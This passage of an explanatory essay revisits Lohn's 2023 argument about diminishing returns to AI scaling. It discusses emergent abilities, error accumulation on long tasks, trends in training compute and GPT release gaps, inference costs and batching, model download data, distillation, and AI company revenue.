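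Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), attribute apparent jumps in ability to the way answers are scored. Lohn accepts their explanation for many cases and illustrates it with multiplication. A model writes the answer one digit at a time, and one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If the chance of getting each digit right is p, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting a ten-digit answer right is p^10. Raising per-digit accuracy from 80% to 95% therefore raises the share of fully correct answers from 11% to 60%, so a steady gain in digit accuracy looks like a sudden jump in arithmetic ability.

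Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

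Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, partly because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer has only one part. Schaeffer and colleagues rightly reply that multiple-choice scoring gives no credit until the right option has the highest probability, however much that probability has already risen. When they rescored LaMDA, a Google model, by the probability it gave to each option, the jumps disappeared.

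Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain these jumps, but the paper reports them only in small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats emergence as contested.

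The dispute matters less than it seems to for someone deciding whether to fund or restrict a larger model. A multiplication with one wrong digit is useless, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that counts, even if the underlying progress is smooth. Lohn suggested breaking important tasks into smaller ones that follow power laws, then using those to predict when the whole task becomes possible. This would help if the smaller tasks are predictable and researchers know how they combine.

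### What small gains do for long tasks

Lohn added a caveat to his diminishing returns: a small improvement might "unlock" something valuable or dangerous. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned a similar thought into a formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, then the number of steps it can finish with probability s is

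steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Increasing its reliability to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, raises that to about 693 steps, or ten times as many.

Much longer tasks would still require far more compute, however. The error in OpenAI's power law is the negative logarithm of the pass rate, and the same logarithm appears in the formula for steps. If each step behaved like a problem on Lohn's curve, ten times the compute would let a model complete tasks only about 1.5 times as long. Tasks ten times as long would take roughly 700,000 times the compute.

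Real progress has been much faster. Researchers at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, timed people on a range of software and reasoning tasks, then found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they report that this length doubled about every seven months, so it more than tripled each year. Training compute grew about fivefold a year, which on Lohn's curve would have increased the length by only about 30% a year. The comparison is rough, since his exponent comes from 23 short problems. Either most of the progress came from something other than scale, or scale helps more on long tasks than his curve implies.

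There is some evidence for both. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model tested, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, with no sign of diminishing returns across the few sizes tested.

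Training models to reason before answering made a bigger difference. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond six without written reasoning, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 came next with 432. But adding numbers is a very artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues accept that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

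The experiment also undermined the formula. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues showed this by planting wrong answers in the record of previous turns. Larger models still had the problem, but the reasoning models tested did not. Models can also complete a task despite making mistakes, and METR found that newer models had become much better at adapting to them.

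Later work shares the basic concern but questions the mathematics. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes sharp declines in performance as tasks get longer, and *LEAD* (2026) reports that scale makes single steps more accurate but does not by itself stop errors from accumulating. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls the independence of errors a useful starting assumption, "not an empirically confirmed law".

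METR's data seemed at first to support that assumption. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human fits the data well. Ord and others later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve.

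Repeated attempts help to tell these cases apart. If the risk is constant, two successes on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a two-hour task. In the first release of METR's data, the five frontier models achieved two successes more often than a constant risk would predict. On Zhao's assumptions, this counts against both a falling and a constant risk. The result is less clear in the second release, where it depends on how METR obtained the human times. The risk may rise during a task, or human time may be a loose measure of difficulty.

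If the assumption of constant risk is even roughly right, the length of task a model can do depends heavily on the reliability required. Ord calculates that a model can do tasks only about a seventieth as long at 99% reliability as at 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 59 minutes, so it would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than a minute. At 10% reliability, it could do tasks of more than three hours. This matters for Lohn's pairing of valuable and risky abilities, because a business that can't check every result needs high reliability, while an attacker who can retry after each failure may need very little. Some dangerous uses could therefore become practical well before the profitable ones.

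## Whether demand for larger models was weakening

If each tenfold increase in compute improves models less, developers and users may eventually stop wanting larger ones. Lohn saw early signs of this in 2023. Growth in training compute had slowed, OpenAI was taking longer between its main models, large models cost more to run, and people were mostly downloading small ones.

### The bend in the growth of training compute

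Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone AI systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Lohn took a later version of their dataset and kept only the models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. He then compared a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which represents a constant growth rate, with a line that bends once.

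A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more constants to adjust. Lohn therefore compared them using the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a score that improves with a closer fit but includes a penalty for each extra constant. He counted a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence. The bent line scored better by 32, which means odds of roughly nine million to one in its favor if both lines were equally likely to begin with.

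The bend seems to be real, but it happened years before Lohn wrote. Epoch AI ran a similar test on frontier models in 2024 and found that growth in training compute slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year. That estimate leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that play the board game Go and used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the later growth rate to 3.3 and raises the BIC difference from 21 to 38, so two unusual systems account for a good part of the bend. A line that allows a sudden break fits about as well and gives 4.8 times a year after 2018, not far below the average of 5.3 since 2010.

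Epoch AI found no further slowdown up to May 2024. If training compute had grown fourfold each year after GPT-3, the largest model would have used 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 that December. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, released in those months, used about 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the earlier slowdown to the small size of early experiments relative to the available hardware, which let researchers scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. If that is right, reluctance to spend did not cause the slowdown.

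According to the latest figure, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. Grok 4 reached about five times that threshold in July. This was 25 times GPT-4's compute, 28 months after GPT-4, or growth of about four times a year.

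No larger training run is known from the 17 months since, although the record would now be about seven times higher had growth continued at the same pace. This could be a slowdown or just a gap in the data, because companies publish so little about their largest models.

Lohn's claim that companies were becoming reluctant to spend doesn't follow from the slowdown in compute growth in 2018. Fivefold annual growth in compute still requires much larger budgets each year, because the performance that a dollar buys has improved by only about 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. The cost of the most expensive known run has grown more slowly but has still doubled every year.

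A better argument for expecting reluctance later came from Epoch AI, which argued in 2025 that investors can't be sure of the returns on very large projects, so they will scale up in steps and wait for results before paying for the next one. The steps also get longer, because buying chips takes about half a year, building a data center takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI guessed that each tenfold increase would add about a year of delay. OpenAI's computing power was then growing about 2.2 times a year, and Epoch AI expected that growth to slow soon. So far it has sped up, and the company's compute spending now triples each year.

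### The gaps between GPT models

Lohn also pointed to the growing gaps between OpenAI's releases. The company took about 250 days to go from the first GPT to GPT-2, about 500 to go from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and about 1,000 to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In June 2023 it said it was still not training GPT-5, which Lohn found believable given the cost and the diminishing returns. If the gaps had kept doubling, GPT-5 would have arrived around September 2028.

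GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, according to Epoch AI's records. The next gap between releases was much shorter, as OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*).

| Model | Release | Days since the last whole-numbered GPT | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | about 500 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
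| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 1,000 | about 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | – | about ten times GPT-4's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 880 | less than GPT-4.5's |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 392 | unpublished |

Longer gaps between GPT generations were to be expected even if OpenAI's demand for compute never weakened. Up to GPT-4, each generation used about 100 times the compute of the last. Achieving that in 500 days requires compute to grow 29-fold a year, which was possible only while language models were small. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train language models caught up with that of the largest other AI systems around mid-2020, and then grew only about fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over 1,000 days, which is about how long GPT-4 took to follow GPT-3.

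The compute behind the later models supports Lohn better than their dates do. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow says that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Judging by how Meta's Llama 3 models improved with size, GPT-4.5 was at least as good as it should have been. Many people still found it disappointing, and OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute.

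Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough example of why. Suppose GPT-4.5 needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods for training reasoning models, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pretraining to GPT-4.5's level. OpenAI could have applied those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it would have needed more data, experiments and time, and its competitors were catching up.

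Other companies made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold yearly growth would have taken them to more than 50 times GPT-4's compute. The record for training compute kept rising, but most of the best models stayed close to GPT-4's scale, which is a slowdown of the kind Lohn described.

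Lohn commented on this period in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a Transformer article published after GPT-5 came out. He said that xAI had spent heavily on Grok and "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", adding that "algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy." In his view, companies choose between pretraining, post-training and inference on economic grounds. This is close to his 2023 position but puts more emphasis on the competing uses for the same chips.

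Those competing uses also explain much of the pause. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the size some expected for GPT-5, would probably have occupied half of them for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. OpenAI wanted more compute than ever, but it had better uses for it than a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI estimated that the company's spending on R&D compute was growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

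Epoch AI predicted that the pause would end, because developers couldn't keep scaling up post-training so fast for much more than a year. GPT-6 Astra fits that prediction. It is OpenAI's largest training project so far, and its pretraining used more than 100,000 GPUs at a data center in Texas, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets" on pretraining as well as on reinforcement learning. If the chips were H100s running for three months at 30% of their top speed, they would have done about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-4.5 needed. Newer chips would have done more. You didn't expect a run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

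### What larger models cost to run

Lohn argued that inference costs give companies another reason to keep models small. His rule is that inference cost grows with the square root of training cost, so a model that costs 100 times as much to train costs ten times as much to run.

The rule comes from the Chinchilla trend, on which training cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, N. So N grows with the square root of training cost. To produce each token, the chips have to load every parameter from memory, which takes time in proportion to N. With two bytes per parameter,

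cost per token = (2N ÷ memory speed) × (price per GPU-hour ÷ 3,600)

A $100 million model would have about 570 billion parameters, which take up 1.14 trillion bytes. An A100 loads about 2 trillion bytes a second, so each token takes 0.57 seconds of one chip's time. At $1.45 an hour, a thousand tokens cost about $0.23, or $0.24 with Lohn's rounding. Spreading the model over more chips saves time but not money, because the developer pays for every chip. (Lohn's appendix gives the memory speed as 2 GB per second, which must be a misprint for 2 TB. At 2 GB, a thousand tokens would cost about $240.)

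OpenAI was charging $0.12 per thousand tokens, so Lohn suggested that it might be recovering only half of its costs. He thought this was consistent with early reports that OpenAI was losing money. But his equation leaves out batching, in which chips load the parameters once and use them for many requests at once. Batching greatly reduces the cost per request for a busy service.

Lohn's comparison with Google's PaLM has the same problem. In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) reported that 64 TPUs running PaLM could write 64 replies at once, each 64 tokens long, in 1.9 seconds. Lohn divided the cost of those seconds by 64 tokens instead of the total of 4,096 and got $0.76 per thousand, which seemed to support his estimate. The real cost of writing was about $0.012 per thousand tokens, plus the cost of reading the users' questions. With 512 replies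 at once, the cost of writing fell to about half a cent per thousand tokens, though each reply took longer.

PaLM has 540 billion parameters, almost as many as Lohn's $100 million model, and the hourly chip prices are nearly the same. His estimate of $0.24 is therefore about 20 times too high for a service that can fill its batches. However, he expected the cost to be lower in practice, and got $0.04 by assuming a smaller model with fewer bits per parameter.

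Batching lowers the cost of running every model, but the square-root rule still holds. Pope and colleagues found that even with large batches, cost was proportional to the number of parameters. The shortest possible delay per token grew more slowly, with roughly the square root of model size. A simple theoretical model in *Inference economics of language models* (2025) predicts the same pattern. On the Chinchilla trend, a model that cost 100 times as much to train would be only about three times slower.

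Newer designs weaken the link between size and running cost. Kimi K2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even the best models became cheaper to use. GPT-4 cost $120 per million tokens ($0.12 per thousand), while Anthropic charged $25 per million for text written by Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Hardware has helped too. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity, according to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

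Companies still have an incentive to use the smallest model that does the job. Lower running costs may be one reason OpenAI kept GPT-5 small, although Epoch AI isn't sure how much they mattered.

### What people download

Lohn used download counts from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models that anyone can download, as evidence about users. In July 2023 its two most popular language models had 110 million and 561 million parameters, and each had more than 40 million downloads a month. Models just below a billion parameters had hundreds of millions of downloads in total, while groups of larger models had tens or hundreds of thousands.

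These totals are weak evidence of demand for chatbots. The most downloaded model was BERT, an older Google model that people use to search and classify text. Many of the downloads also may not reflect real use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between 2020 and 2025, and found that outdated automatic software inflates the download counts for models from before 2023. One popular program, for example, downloads a model with 125 million parameters every time its developers test their code.

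Lohn's comparison within Meta's LLaMA family is much better, because the models differ mainly in size. The version with 7 billion parameters was downloaded 25 times as often as the one with 65 billion. Lohn suggested that the small model was good enough for many narrow tasks and ran on a single GPU, while the large one usually needed several. The difference in downloads shows that people who run models on their own hardware prefer small ones. But download counts probably understate how much people use the large models, because a company can download one once and serve it to thousands of customers.

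Later download data give mixed evidence. The average size of a downloaded model rose 25-fold, from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a minority of users with powerful hardware moved to very large models while most kept using models of similar size. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the most downloaded was DeepSeek-R1, which has hundreds of billions of parameters, but the top ten also included models with a billion parameters or fewer.

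Longpre and colleagues also found that newly created models were larger on average than downloaded ones, and that their size was growing faster. They think users may be more than a year behind developers because they lack the hardware to keep up. If so, some of the preference for small models that Lohn saw was a delay in adopting larger ones.

### Distillation

Lohn thought that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, might push the field further toward small models. His main example was Alpaca, which researchers at Stanford made by training the smallest LLaMA on a few hundred dollars' worth of ChatGPT's answers. They reported that human judges found it comparable to ChatGPT. Other researchers then showed that Alpaca had copied much more of ChatGPT's style than of its knowledge, but later techniques narrowed the gap again.

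It is unclear how common distillation has become. Longpre and colleagues found no rise in distilled models' share of downloads, but they found a rise for models trained with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which often rely on a larger model as a teacher.

Distillation is weak evidence of falling demand for large models, since someone first has to train a large model to distill from. Lohn recognized this and suggested that a company might train one large model to produce many cheap ones. He worried more that competitors would copy a model that the original developer had paid to train.

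### The models that nobody can download

Lohn warned that the most capable models are not on Hugging Face, so its data may leave out the users who need those models most. This caveat turned out to matter more than the download figures. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from an annual rate of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The total is somewhat inflated, because Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its own share. You and Bye also think coding agents may have caused a temporary surge in 2026. Even so, the competitors Lohn worried about have not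 stopped the leading developers from earning revenue.

But customers are paying for capable models, which are not always the largest. GPT-5 replaced a model that had taken more compute to train, and revenue kept growing. The figures are still hard to reconcile with weakening demand for scale, because the revenue also pays for the next round of chips.
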